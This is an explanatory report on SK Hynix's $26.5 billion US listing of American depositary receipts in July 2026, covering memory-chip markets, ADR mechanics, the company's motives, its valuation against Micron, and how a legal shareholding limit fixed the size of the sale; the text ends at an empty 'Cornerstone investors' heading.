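# SK Hynix's US share listing of July 2026

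## SK Hynix, memory chips for AI, and how a foreign share trades in New York

SK Hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised $26.5 billion in July 2026 by selling new shares in New York, the most a foreign company had ever raised in a US share sale. It had announced on 24 June that it would seek up to 45.45 trillion won ($29.43 billion), according to Reuters' *South Korea's SK Hynix says to raise up to $29 billion* (2026). It planned to issue 17.79 million new shares and list them on Nasdaq as American depositary receipts (ADRs), securities that trade in the United States and represent shares of a foreign company. On 9 July it set the price at $149 per ADR. Trading began the next day, with a first trade at $170 and a close of $168.01 (Fortune, 2026). Gordon (2026) notes in *How SK Hynix just pulled off the second-largest U.S. share sale* that only SpaceX, which had raised $86 billion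 a month earlier, had ever sold more stock in the United States.

### DRAM, NAND and high-bandwidth memory

Memory chips hold the data that processors work on, and SK Hynix makes two main kinds. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's fast short-term memory, and it loses its contents unless the system keeps refreshing them. NAND flash is slower but keeps data with the power off, so it is used for storage in phones and solid-state drives. DRAM brought in 77.3% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and NAND 22.0%, according to SK Hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the version of its prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 6 July. The remainder comes mostly from making other firms' chips to order.

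High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a type of DRAM, ties the company to AI. A processor running a large AI model can calculate faster than ordinary memory can deliver data, so some of its computing capacity goes unused, a problem engineers call the memory wall. HBM eases this problem by stacking DRAM chips, typically eight or twelve, and placing the stack right beside the processor. The maker bores microscopic holes through the silicon and connects the layers with vertical electrodes. Data travels a wider and shorter path, so more of it arrives each second and the transfer uses less power. The research firm Gartner put the 2025 price of HBM at more than five times that of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte.

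SK Hynix developed the first HBM chip with the US chip designer AMD in 2013, when there was little demand for it, and kept investing in the technology. Gordon credits the company with a ten-year lead over its rivals Samsung Electronics and Micron by the time AI companies needed HBM in bulk.

Those rivals now sell HBM too, but SK Hynix still leads the market, with 56.4% of world HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. It ranked second in DRAM as a whole, including HBM, with 29.1%, and second in NAND with 18.5%. Three companies hold more than 90% of the DRAM market. Two customers accounted for 27.2% of SK Hynix's first-quarter revenue, and its US sales offices booked 64.7% of the total, so a change of plan at a few American technology companies would quickly affect its results.

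### The memory cycle

Memory makers have always gone through booms and busts, largely because new chip plants take years to build. Jing Jie Yu, a Morningstar analyst whom Gordon quotes, estimates that new capacity takes at least two to three years to arrive. Makers order plants when prices are high, the plants open at about the same time, and prices fall if demand has weakened by then. A struggling maker cannot cut its spending much, because it has to keep investing in plants and research to stay competitive.

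The last downturn began in the third quarter of 2022. In 2023 SK Hynix spent more making its chips than it received from selling them, even before research and administrative costs, and it lost 9.1 trillion won. It made a profit of 42.9 trillion won in 2025 and 40.3 trillion in the first three months of 2026.

| Period | Revenue (trillion won) | Net profit (trillion won) | Range of closing prices in Seoul (won) |
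|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32.8 | −9.1 | 75,600–141,500 |
| 2024 | 66.2 | 19.8 | 131,000–241,000 |
| 2025 | 97.1 | 42.9 | 164,800–651,000 |
| January–March 2026 | 52.6 | 40.3 | 677,000–1,099,000 |

Higher prices account for the last jump. In the first quarter of 2026, usually the slowest of the year for memory, SK Hynix sold about as much DRAM, measured in bits, as in the quarter before, but the average price per bit in dollars rose by a mid-60s percentage. NAND volume fell by around 10%, while the price rose by a mid-70s percentage. DRAM prices had already risen by a mid-20s percentage at the end of 2025, so a bit of DRAM sold for about twice as much in early 2026 as it had two quarters before.

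When prices rise that fast and costs do not, most of the extra revenue is profit. Revenue nearly tripled from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, while the cost of making the chips rose by 44.6%, partly because of profit-linked staff bonuses. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 57.3% to 79.3%. If prices fell as fast and costs did not, profit would shrink just as quickly.

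The shortage behind these prices extends well beyond HBM. HBM uses more silicon wafers than ordinary DRAM, and makers have limited clean-room space, so the rush into HBM cut the supply of other memory. AI data centres also began to buy more ordinary server memory. Gartner estimated that traditional DRAM prices were 45.2% higher in the fourth quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and forecast a year-on-year rise of 136.4% for the first quarter of 2026. SK Hynix, though famous for HBM, therefore probably owed much of its record quarter to ordinary memory chips, whose prices have held up less well than HBM's in the past.

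Part of the 40.3 trillion won came from investments rather than chip sales. SK Hynix had invested in Kioxia, a Japanese NAND maker, in 2018, and the boom sharply raised Kioxia's market value. In the first quarter, SK Hynix booked 9.9 trillion won in gains on its financial investments and 4.0 trillion in dividends, both mainly from Kioxia. The chip business itself earned about 37.6 trillion won before tax (gross profit minus research and administrative costs), or about 80% of the 47.2 trillion it earned in all of 2025. Net profit for the quarter, which includes the investment income, was 94% of the 2025 total.

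SK Hynix argued in its filing that AI may have softened the memory cycle, because businesses building data centres plan further ahead than people buying phones and laptops. Gartner's figures put business customers at 43.1% of the memory market in 2025, up from 26.5% in 2020. The argument is reasonable, but it covers only demand. Plants still take time to build, and SK Hynix itself aims to double its wafer capacity within five years. The company also listed the cycle first among the risks to investors.

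The boom had made the company rich for the time being. At the end of March 2026 it held 54.3 trillion won in cash and short-term investments and had 19.3 trillion won of borrowings. It told investors that its operations and financing arrangements would probably cover its needs for the next twelve months and beyond.

### From near-collapse to a record share price

SK Hynix has been through a worse bust than the one in 2023. It began in 1983 as Hyundai Electronics, and in 1999 it bought LG's memory business, which left it deep in debt. Then a worldwide glut brought DRAM prices down. Starting in 2001, its creditors cancelled some of its debt, extended its repayment deadlines, lowered the interest and swapped loans for shares. According to Gordon, the Korean government also helped with the bailouts. The company left the Hyundai group under the name Hynix and spent about a decade on its own, until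 the former creditors sold their remaining stake to SK Telecom in February 2012. SK Square, a holding company that split off from SK Telecom in 2021, is now the largest shareholder, with 20.5% at the end of March 2026.

The company's common share, which trades on the Korea Exchange (the "Seoul share" from here on), closed between 75,600 and 141,500 won in 2023. The low came in the first quarter and the high in the last, even though the company made very heavy losses that year. Investors were buying because they expected a recovery that had not yet appeared in the accounts. This is common in cyclical businesses, so the share price may be a poor guide to current profit.

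SK Hynix's share price passed 600,000 won in late 2025 and a million in the first quarter of 2026. It rose most steeply in the second quarter, when the closing price ranged from 830,000 won to a record 2,919,000 won in June, nearly 39 times its 2023 low. At that price, the company's roughly 711 million outstanding shares were worth about 2,076 trillion won, or roughly $1.35 trillion.

### How an ADR comes into being

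An ADR lets an American own a share in a Korean company without dealing on the Korean market. SK Hynix first issued the 17.79 million new common shares and deposited them with a custodian, the Korea Securities Depository in Busan. Once the custodian had confirmed the deposit, Citibank in New York, which acts as depositary, issued 177.9 million ADRs against them, ten for every share. Citibank delivered the ADRs to the banks running the sale, and these passed them on to the investors who had bought at $149. The shares themselves stay in Korea. Only the claims on them change hands on Nasdaq. (In the prospectus the security appears as an "American depositary share", or ADS; in everyday use ADR means the same thing.)

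These steps continued after trading began. SK Hynix's final *Prospectus* (2026) gave about 14 July as the delivery date, two business days after the first trades on Nasdaq. In its statement on the debut, SK Hynix (2026) scheduled the listing of the new shares in Seoul for 29 July. The ADRs would therefore trade in New York for almost three weeks before the shares they represent were due to trade in Seoul.

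Korean law regards the depositary, Citibank, as the shareholder, so anything ADR holders receive from the company comes through Citibank. SK Hynix pays dividends in won, and Citibank converts them into dollars, deducts its fees and any tax, and distributes the rest. The regular quarterly dividend is 375 won per Seoul share, or about 2.4 US cents per ADR. Citibank may charge up to 5 cents per ADR for distributing a cash dividend, so the maximum fee would take the entire payment. Few people will have bought the ADRs for income, since the dividends for all of 2025 came to about 20 cents per ADR.

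Holders tell Citibank how to vote the shares their ADRs represent, and Citibank tries to follow their instructions. It generally doesn't vote shares for which it receives no instructions. SK Hynix gave no assurance that voting papers would reach American holders in time.

ADR holders do not have all the rights of direct shareholders. Korean shareholders who oppose a merger can, in certain cases, make the company buy their shares. An ADR holder who wants to do this must first exchange the ADRs for the underlying shares. If SK Hynix offers new shares to its existing owners, Citibank, the depositary, need not extend the offer to ADR holders unless US securities law allows it and exercising the rights is practicable. The company and the bank can also amend the agreement that governs the ADRs without asking the holders. Holders have also waived trial by jury in disputes over the agreement.

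ADR holders have a right to withdraw the underlying shares, which cannot be taken away except where the law requires it. A holder can surrender ADRs in multiples of ten, pay a fee of up to 5 cents on each, and receive Seoul shares. Converting Seoul shares into ADRs is much more restricted, which is relevant to the gap that later opened between the two prices.

### What American investors could buy before, and what SK Hynix must tell them now

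Before July 2026, Americans could buy SK Hynix's Seoul shares if they had a broker with access to Korea and were willing to trade in won. Depositary receipts for whole shares were listed in Luxembourg. Dealers also traded receipts over the counter in the United States, outside any exchange, but volume was thin, which makes it hard to buy or sell much without moving the price. The new ADRs trade in dollars during US hours and are generally easier for Americans to trade than stocks on foreign exchanges, according to Axios' *SK Hynix plans $28 billion stock offering*.

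A foreign company listed on Nasdaq has to disclose less than an American one. SK Hynix does not have to file the quarterly reports or prompt notices of major events that US companies must file. It has four months after the end of the year to file its annual report, while SK Hynix says a large US company has 75 days. It is also exempt from the US rule against giving material information to selected investors first, and its insiders are exempt from the rule that makes them hand back profits from quick trades in their own company's shares.

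In practice the gap is smaller than it appears from this list. Korean law already requires SK Hynix to report every quarter and to publish its annual report within 90 days. The company must also file in the United States any material information it makes public in Korea. American shareholders should therefore get quarterly figures much as they would from Micron, though possibly with less detail.

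The exemptions from corporate governance rules may matter more. Nasdaq requires American companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards and independent committees for pay and nominations, but SK Hynix can follow Korean practice instead. Its audit committee must still meet the basic US standard, and its management must assess the company's internal financial controls starting with its second annual report to the US regulator.

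## Why SK Hynix wanted US shareholders and new money

SK Hynix said in its prospectus that it would spend the money from the sale on factories and equipment, and on the day of the debut it added that it wanted a broader base of shareholders. Analysts and fund managers talked more about bringing its share price closer to that of Micron, its American rival, and getting into the US stock indexes that large funds copy. These aims overlap, since new buyers and index funds were supposed to lift the price. Of the four reasons, the need for money is the most doubtful.

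### The factories

The spending plan covers two buildings in South Korea. One is the first factory at Yongin, a new complex where SK Hynix intends to make HBM and other high-end DRAM. Construction began in February 2025, and the first clean room should open in early 2027. The other is P&T7, a plant in Cheongju for packaging, the stage at which a chipmaker assembles finished silicon into products it can sell. SK Hynix put the cost of the two at 50 trillion won and had spent 4.5 trillion by the end of May, leaving 45.5 trillion to fund by 2030.

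| Trillion won | Total cost | Spent by May 2026 | Rest of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Still to spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Yongin factory (without equipment) | 31.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| P&T7 packaging plant (with equipment) | 19.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| Together | 50.0 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 45.5 |

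A further 11.9 trillion won is for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns on silicon wafers. SK Hynix expects to receive them by December 2027. That brings the total to 57.4 trillion won.

The sale covered about 70% of the cost. In its 6 July filing, SK Hynix assumed a price of $158.14 per ADR and expected to receive $28.0 billion after fees. It told investors that each $1 reduction in the price would lower the proceeds by about $177 million, so at $149 it received roughly $26.4 billion, or 39.7 trillion won at that day's exchange rate. It planned to cover the rest of the cost from its own cash flow, loans and bonds.

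The list omits some large costs. The Yongin figure covers only the building, and much of the cost of a chip factory is in the machines inside it. In the week before the sale, SK Hynix also promised another 100 trillion won for new plants, one of them for NAND, as part of a government-backed investment drive, according to The Straits Times' *Chip giant SK Hynix to launch $36 billion US listing* (2026). The company therefore has very large bills ahead, but they don't fall due soon, and some of them are still only announcements.

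### Whether the company needed to sell shares

The near-term part of the plan was small compared with SK Hynix's earnings. The plan calls for spending 32 trillion won on the two buildings and the EUV machines by the end of 2027, less than the chip business earned before tax in the first three months of 2026 (about 37.6 trillion won). Another 16.1 trillion won of the spending falls in 2029 and 2030, three or four years after the company raised the money in July 2026. Until then, it may keep the money in investments that earn interest.

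Kwak Noh-jung, the chief executive, told shareholders in March that the company wanted more than 100 trillion won of net cash (cash and short-term investments minus borrowings) so that it could keep investing "under any circumstances". That target helps explain the sale, because the company had 35 trillion won at the end of that month. Lee (2026), in *SK Hynix to list on Nasdaq next month*, calculated that the 45 trillion the company then hoped to raise would bring the total to 80 trillion, and noted that analysts expected a second-quarter profit of more than 50 trillion. On those numbers, 100 trillion by the end of the year looked easily achievable.

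The 100 trillion won looked within reach without the sale too. Analysts were forecasting a net profit of 221 trillion won for 2026, according to Lipschultz, Wittenstein and Shen (2026), in *SK Hynix seeks access to AI investors in $29 billion U.S. listing*. SK Hynix had made 40 trillion in the first quarter, which left about 181 trillion for the other three, an average of about 60 trillion a quarter and more than the share sale raised. Profit is not the same as cash, and some of this would go on plants and dividends, but if the forecasts were about right, the company would probably have passed 100 trillion won around the turn of the year on its own earnings.

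If the forecasts were right, selling shares was also an expensive way to raise money. The new shareholders paid about six times the profit per share that analysts expected for the coming year, so every 100 won they invested bought a claim on 16 or 17 won of annual profit. Borrowing cost SK Hynix far less, about 3.5% a year, based on the 167 billion won of interest it paid in the first quarter and its borrowings of 19.3 trillion won at the end of that quarter.

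However, debt has to be repaid even in bad years, and SK Hynix has had some very bad ones. It lost 9.1 trillion won in 2023 and depended on its creditors' patience in 2001, so it has reason to like money it doesn't have to repay. If profits fall well short of the forecasts, SK Hynix will also have done well to sell shares at six times expected earnings. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, said of the sale in an interview that CNA carried on 10 July, "They're seeing excessive valuations, and they want to take advantage of it." The company's Seoul shares were then about 630% above their price a year earlier, even after losing a quarter of their value in two weeks.

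SK Hynix could also have raised money from large technology companies, which had offered to invest in its production plants, but it chose not to depend on the capital of particular customers, according to a Korean news report from June, *빅테크 투자 제안 뿌리친 SK하이닉스, 美 ADR 상장 초읽기* (서, 2026). The terms of those offers are not public. Unlike shareholders in New York, a customer that pays for a factory will normally want a say in who gets the chips, and keeping that control is valuable to the maker in a shortage.

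Two further facts suggest that SK Hynix did not need the money. The company said it limited the size of the offering because the law requires SK Square, its largest shareholder, to keep at least 20% of the company, so the cost of the factories did not set the limit. And on 19 August, less than six weeks after pricing the sale, it announced that it would spend up to 40 trillion won, almost exactly what it had raised, on buying back its Seoul shares. HK01's *SK海力士ADR升近半成 豪推40萬億韓元回購計劃*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described the company as in no urgent need of more cash. That seems right for 2026. The best argument for raising the money is that it would insure the company against the next downturn, but the buyback, if completed, would use up about as much cash as the sale raised.

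### A broader base of shareholders

In its statement on the debut, SK Hynix said it planned to widen its investor base through the US market and to establish itself as a "Core AI Partner". It also expected the listing to deepen its partnerships with other technology companies.

The listing removed some obstacles for American investors. Those who owned the Seoul shares had to trade them outside US market hours, and the thinly traded over-the-counter receipts had performed worse than the shares they represented, according to Lipschultz and colleagues. Di Zhou, a portfolio manager at Thornburg Investment Management, told them that the offering was aimed at investors who had no access to the Korean market.

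Thornburg already owned SK Hynix shares, however. Large professional investors who were serious about memory chips could generally buy shares in Seoul, so the listing mattered most to smaller investors and to funds that buy only US-listed securities. Kim Forrest of Bokeh Capital Partners, a Micron shareholder, thought it could attract people who owned no memory-chip stocks. Forrest still did not plan to buy, because of differences in how companies with ADRs are governed. Daniel Morgan of Synovus Trust, who held a few of the old over-the-counter receipts, preferred to wait and see.

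The new shareholder base is also small. The ADRs represent only 2.4% of SK Hynix's shares, and they may not all belong to first-time investors. The rest of the shares trade in Seoul, and restrictions on converting them into ADRs make it hard for that percentage to grow.

SK Hynix secured its most important partnership before the listing. In June, it agreed with Nvidia to develop memory tailored to Nvidia's processors and to supply it over the long term, according to Lee. Nvidia buys SK Hynix's chips because it needs them. A Nasdaq listing may make SK Hynix better known in the United States, but it is hard to see which contract would depend on the listing.

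### The valuation gap with Micron

The aim investors discussed most was a higher valuation. They usually measured it by the forward earnings multiple, which is a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. Both memory makers had low multiples for companies whose profits were growing so fast, presumably because investors doubted that the profits would last. SK Hynix had the lower multiple, although it leads the market in HBM.

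Lipschultz and colleagues put SK Hynix's valuation multiple at 6.2 and Micron's at 7 on 5 July. Five days later CNA, citing LSEG data, gave 5.8 and about 7. SK Hynix's Seoul share price would have had to rise by 13% to match Micron's multiple on the first pair of figures and by 21% on the second.

The fall in the share price can explain the change in SK Hynix's figure. The shares closed at 2,425,000 won on 3 July and averaged about 2,180,000 won, a tenth less, over the three trading days before the pricing. The sources may also have used different groups of analysts.

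Micron's multiple had moved much further, from above 11 on 22 June to 7. Its shares fell by 14% in the week before 5 July, but that accounts for less than half of the drop in the multiple. Other price moves or higher profit forecasts must explain the rest.

The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the date. At its June record of 2,919,000 won, the Seoul share would have cost about 7.5 times the profits that analysts were forecasting in early July. If SK Hynix was near that multiple when Micron was at 11, Micron was almost 50% more expensive. Most of the gap had closed by the time SK Hynix sold its ADRs, because Micron's multiple had fallen towards SK Hynix's. The listing could hardly have caused that fall, which left a smaller gap for it to close.

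The usual explanation for the gap was that foreign investors could not easily buy SK Hynix shares. Jung Ui-hyeon, who runs exchange-traded funds (ETFs) at the Korean asset manager Mirae Asset Global Investments, made this argument at a seminar in June and said a New York listing would lead investors to judge the company alongside American chip companies. Jung cited the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which listed ADRs in New York in 1997 and later rose to a higher valuation, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix ADR listing could attract W7tr in passive inflows*. At the time, brokers were raising their price targets for the Seoul shares to between 4.2 million and 5 million won. Jung's argument warrants some caution because Mirae Asset sells funds that hold SK Hynix and recommended several of them at the same seminar.

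HSBC made a more measured estimate, raising the price-to-book multiple at which it values SK Hynix by 20%, from 2.8 to 3.4, according to The Straits Times. This multiple compares the share price with the company's net assets, so it can't be compared with the earnings multiples above. In early July the Seoul shares traded at nearly eleven times the company's tangible net assets at the end of March, so HSBC must have been using a forecast of much larger net assets. The bank cited easier access for global investors and friendlier treatment of shareholders. Only the first has to do with the listing. The second suggests that part of the discount came from how much of its profit SK Hynix was expected to share, which the company could have changed without listing in New York.

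On 19 August the ADRs cost about 40% more than the Seoul shares they represent. That gap was wider than the one between SK Hynix and Micron in July, so if access was the obstacle, removing it had a large effect on the ADRs. But Sanjeev Rana, head of research at CLSA Securities Korea, said that SK Hynix had probably hoped the ADRs would also raise the valuation of its ordinary shares, and that this had not yet happened, HK01 reported. TSMC's history suggests that it may not happen fully for a long time. In early July, nearly thirty years after TSMC's listing, its ADRs still cost about 13% more than its shares in Taiwan.

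Since then, the fall in AI stocks has outweighed any effect of the listing. By late October the Seoul share was 56% below its record, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士傳配16兆韓元特別股利 兩檔槓桿ETF將清算退場*. The ADR closed at $124.28 on 23 November, up 20% in a day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's US-traded shares surge 20% after Huang's reinstatement as Nvidia CEO* (2026). On the profit forecasts of early July, that price is four to five times forward earnings, depending on the exchange rate. This is only a rough guide, because analysts will have revised their forecasts since, and it doesn't show whether the gap with Micron has narrowed. It suggests that investors either pay less for SK Hynix's expected profits than they did before it listed or now expect much smaller profits.

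### What research on foreign listings has found

*Why are foreign firms listed in the U.S. worth more?* (2004), by Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, compared foreign companies that had US listings at the end of 1997 with companies from the same countries that did not. Tobin's q, which measures a company's market value against the value of its assets, was 16.5% higher for the companies with a US listing, and 37% higher for those on the major exchanges.

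One explanation for why foreign companies list in the US is that US rules make it harder for a controlling shareholder to run a company for personal benefit at the expense of other shareholders. Outside investors then pay more for the shares, so the company can raise money for growth more cheaply. This argument applies only weakly to SK Hynix, which may follow Korean practice instead of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors and was hardly short of money for growth.

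A comparison at a single date also can't show which came first, the listing or the high valuation. Juan Carlos Gozzi, Ross Levine and Sergio Schmukler tracked more than 9,000 companies in 74 countries over time in *Internationalization and the evolution of corporate valuation* (2008). They found that Tobin's q rose before companies went to foreign markets and in the year they did so, then fell sharply the year after. So companies tend to list abroad when their shares are already expensive. SK Hynix's share price has followed the same pattern so far, although the fall in AI stocks would have hurt it wherever it was listed.

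### Index funds

An index fund is meant to give its investors the same return as a list of stocks, such as the 100 companies in the Nasdaq-100, so it holds every stock on the list in proportion to its weight. The fund has to buy a company's shares when the company joins the list, whatever the price, and sell them when it leaves. Index funds buy these shares from other investors rather than from the company, so SK Hynix benefits from joining an index only if the buying raises its share price.

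Jung estimated in June that entry into three US chip-stock indexes would bring $4.55 billion of such buying. The ADR has joined at least one of them. In September it entered the index that SMH, the largest US-listed chip fund, tracks, with a weight of about 4.8%, according to 이 in *삼성운용 KODEX 미국반도체, SK하이닉스 ADR 편입*. SMH had about $70 billion of assets, so it would have needed about $3.4 billion of the ADRs. That is about an eighth of the ADRs SK Hynix sold in July, and it makes Jung's estimate look realistic.

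Analysts also expected the ADR to enter the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a widely followed measure of American chip stocks. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026) limits the index to the 30 largest chip companies listed in the United States and allows ADRs. SK Hynix would rank near the top if the whole company's value counted, but its place would be much less certain if only the ADRs counted, which were worth about $22 billion in late November. It is unclear whether the ADR has joined the index.

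The Nasdaq-100 is the best known of these indexes, and funds tracking it hold more than $800 billion, but it may matter least. Korean analysts expected the ADR to enter in December, according to 金融界's *韩媒：SK海力士有望年底前被纳入纳斯达克100指数，三星电子也考虑在美上市* (2026). They warned that its weight would be small because SK Hynix had issued few ADRs relative to its size, and estimated that ETFs would buy about 2% of the ADRs. That is roughly $530 million at the offer price, less than a sixth of what SMH alone would have needed. Nasdaq will announce the new members on 11 December, and the changes take effect on 21 December, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

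## How the number of shares and the price were set

SK Hynix issued few ADRs for a company of its size because Korean law requires SK Square to keep a 20% stake, which left room for hardly any more. The board therefore fixed the number of new shares at 17.79 million on 24 June, or 2.5% of the shares then in issue, so only the price could still change the amount raised. The likely price fell with the Seoul share price until 9 July, when the banks had orders for more than seven times the ADRs on offer and sold them for slightly more than the price of the same shares in Seoul.

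### Treasury shares, the first plan

A company that lists abroad can issue new shares or use treasury shares, which are its own shares that it has bought back and kept. SK Hynix first considered using treasury shares for its US listing, and disclosed this in December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Accelerates U.S. Listing... Evolving from K-Memory to Global AI Company* (2026). Korean media reports put the size of the potential listing at about 2.4% of the company, according to Chen and Hsiao, in *SK Hynix says no decision yet on potential US ADR listing*. That would have been about 17.5 million shares, very close to the number it sold in July.

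On 28 January 2026, SK Hynix disclosed that its board had voted to cancel 15.3 million treasury shares, most of those it held, on 9 February. This would cut the number of shares in issue from 728,002,365 to 712,702,365 (DigitalToday, 2026). The cancelled shares were worth 12.24 trillion won at the previous day's closing price of 800,000 won. SK Hynix presented the cancellation as a return to shareholders after a record year.

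The government was also pushing companies in this direction. A proposed change to Korea's Commercial Act would require them to cancel the shares they buy back (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix launches campaign for listing depositary receipts in US*). Kim Sun-woo, an analyst at Meritz Securities, thought that listing new shares fitted this policy. Keeping treasury shares and then selling them to foreign investors would have gone against the bill's purpose.

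By late June SK Hynix had about 1.6 million treasury shares left, far too few for a large listing, though it could still have bought more. The Korea Corporate Governance Forum, a non-profit group of investors and lawyers, welcomed the cancellation of treasury shares in January but urged the company to buy back more shares quickly and list those in New York, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Governance Forum Welcomes SK Hynix Treasury Share Cancellation...Recommends ADR Issuance*. In March the forum proposed that SK Hynix buy 10% to 15% of its outstanding shares, cancel some and list the rest in an offering of $20 billion to $30 billion, so that the ADRs would be easy to trade.

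The July sale fell within that range, but SK Hynix would have struggled to pay for the forum's approach of buying existing shares. At the late-March Seoul price of just under a million won a share, 10% of the company would have cost about 71 trillion won. SK Hynix had 54.3 trillion won in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, and large purchases would also have pushed the price up. The forum opposed issuing new shares because they dilute existing holders, and other shareholders made the same complaint.

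Issuing new shares, though, diluted existing shareholders only slightly more than the original plan to sell treasury shares would have. Treasury shares have no votes while the company holds them. Selling 15.3 million of them would have put 15.3 million more shares into investors' hands, as would cancelling them and issuing the same number of new ones. SK Hynix cancelled them and issued about 2.5 million more shares than it cancelled. It also got a much better price than it could have in January, when the cancelled shares were worth 12.24 trillion won. The same number of new shares brought in about 34 trillion won in July.

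### The 20% ceiling

The cancellation mattered more for the legal limit. Korea's fair trade law requires a holding company to own a minimum share of each subsidiary. For listed subsidiaries the minimum has been 30% since 30 December 2021, but companies that became holding companies before that date may keep to the old 20% for subsidiaries they already held. SK Square became a holding company before the change, so the 20% minimum applies to its stake in SK Hynix. Under the 30% minimum, that stake would already be almost ten percentage points too small.

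Chey Tae-won, the SK Group's chairman, controls the group through a chain of shareholdings that includes SK Square's stake in SK Hynix. Chey owns 17.9% of SK Inc., which owns 32.1% of SK Square, which owned 20.5% of SK Hynix before the sale. These stakes give Chey an indirect interest of about 1.2% in SK Hynix, yet the Korea Fair Trade Commission treats Chey as controlling the whole group. Minimum stake requirements limit how far control can exceed ownership in such a chain.

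The prospectus puts SK Square's holding at 146,100,000 shares. If these must make up at least 20% of all the shares in issue, the largest possible number of new shares follows from two steps:

- 146,100,000 ÷ 0.20 = 730,500,000 shares in issue at most
- 730,500,000 − 712,702,365 = 17,797,635 new shares at most

The board approved 17,790,000 shares, 7,635 below the ceiling. Lee gives the difference as 10,000, using a rounded ceiling of 17.8 million. The sale reduced SK Square's stake to 20.0002%, 1,527 shares above its legal minimum.

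No other rule came close to limiting the sale. Existing shareholders in a Korean company generally have the first right to buy new shares, but SK Hynix's articles of incorporation let the board issue shares to outsiders for certain purposes, including depositary receipts, up to 30% of the total in issue. That would have been about 214 million shares, twelve times the number it sold. The board could therefore approve the sale without a shareholder vote. The company only had to give shareholders two weeks' notice before the buyers paid, and it gave them almost three.

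The February cancellation had created most of this room. Before the cancellation, SK Hynix had 728,002,365 shares in issue and could have added only 2,497,635, about a seventh of what it went on to sell, without taking SK Square below 20%. Cancelling 15.3 million shares raised that limit by the same number. Otherwise, the company would have had to take the rest from its treasury shares. Selling those would not have affected SK Square's percentage, because the law counts all issued shares, including the ones a company holds itself.

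It is unclear whether SK Hynix cancelled the shares partly to make room for the ADR sale. The company gave shareholder value as its reason, but on the day of the announcement it also confirmed that it was still considering a US listing. In *시동걸린 주주환원*, a March research note from SK Securities, Choi (2026) pointed out that the cancellation had raised SK Square's stake from 20.1% to 20.5% and expected it to stay above 20% after the sale. Anyone with those figures could have worked out three months early that the sale would be no larger than about 2.5% of the company.

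SK Square could have raised the ceiling by buying more SK Hynix shares, since each one would have allowed five more shares in issue. It probably couldn't have afforded many. Doubling the size of the sale would have required SK Square to buy about 3.6 million more shares, which would have cost about 9 trillion won at the late-June price. Choi's accounts for SK Square show 1.3 trillion won of cash at the end of 2025.

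SK Hynix now has almost no room to issue new shares. If SK Square's holding stays the same, SK Hynix will have to cancel about as many shares as it issues to back any further ADRs. Kim (2026) drew the same conclusion in *SK하이닉스 ADR 상장 이벤트 분석 (Feat. SK스퀘어)*, a DS Investment & Securities note published four days after the pricing, and expected the company to buy back and cancel shares.

Yonhap's *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026) gives the number of common shares backing the ADRs as 22.5 million. This must be a mistake, because the report also gives a total of 177.9 million ADRs, each representing a tenth of a share, which makes 17.79 million shares. SK Hynix's filings and the announcement by its American lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb's *SK hynix in $26.5 Billion Public Offering* (2026), both give 17.79 million. Issuing 22.5 million shares would also have reduced SK Square's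 stake to 19.9%, below the legal minimum.

### A fixed number of shares and a moving price

SK Hynix confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 24 March. Confidential submission lets a company deal with the regulator's questions before investors see the document. The next day, SK Hynix told the Korean market that it hoped to list within the year but had not settled the size or timing.

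Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Weighs US Float to Raise Up to $10 Billion* (2026) had already relayed a Korean newspaper report that the listing could raise 10 trillion to 15 trillion won. In Reuters' *SK Hynix files for US listing* (2026), a person with direct knowledge of the discussions had said the company would list 2% to 3% of its shares and could raise as much as $14 billion. The same person expected some of the money to go to a factory in Indiana, which is not in the spending plan SK Hynix published in June.

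The person who spoke to Reuters was right about the number of shares, as the final 2.5% is in the middle of the range. These estimates were far below the $26.5 billion that SK Hynix raised because the price of the Seoul share rose from about 995,000 won in late March to about 2,555,000 won when the board voted on 24 June. At the March price, the shares sold in July would have brought in about $12 billion.

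| Date | Seoul share (won) | Price per ADR | Value of 17.79 million shares (trillion won) | Value (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March, for comparison | about 995,000 | about $67 | 17.7 | about 12 |
| 24 June, board vote | about 2,555,000 | about $165 | 45.45 | 29.4 |
| 6 July, updated prospectus | 2,425,000 | $158.14 | 43.1 | 28.1 |
| 9 July, pricing | 2,186,000 | $149.00 | about 40 | 26.5 |

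American companies going public usually publish a price range and adjust it as orders come in. SK Hynix did not need a range because its shares already had a price in Seoul. The $158.14 in the 6 July filing is the Seoul closing price of 3 July, divided by ten and converted into dollars. Renaissance Capital's *Korea-listed memory chip giant SK hynix sets terms* (2026) used it as the proposed price, but it only indicated what the ADRs would cost if nothing changed.

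The Seoul share price then fell another 10% before the pricing. SK Hynix sold the number of shares it had announced in June, but at a lower price. Yonhap described the result as a downward revision of the fundraising target from 43 trillion won, and according to The Straits Times' *Chip giant SK Hynix raises $34 billion* (2026), volatility in the shares had apparently scaled the target back. Both descriptions make it sound as if the company had decided to sell fewer shares.

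Between the board's vote and the pricing, the Seoul share price fell by about 14%, while the dollar amount to be raised fell by 10%. The amount fell less because the won rose by about 2% against the dollar in those two weeks, which raised the dollar value of each share, and because buyers of the ADRs paid about 3% more than the Seoul price.

### Cornerstone investors

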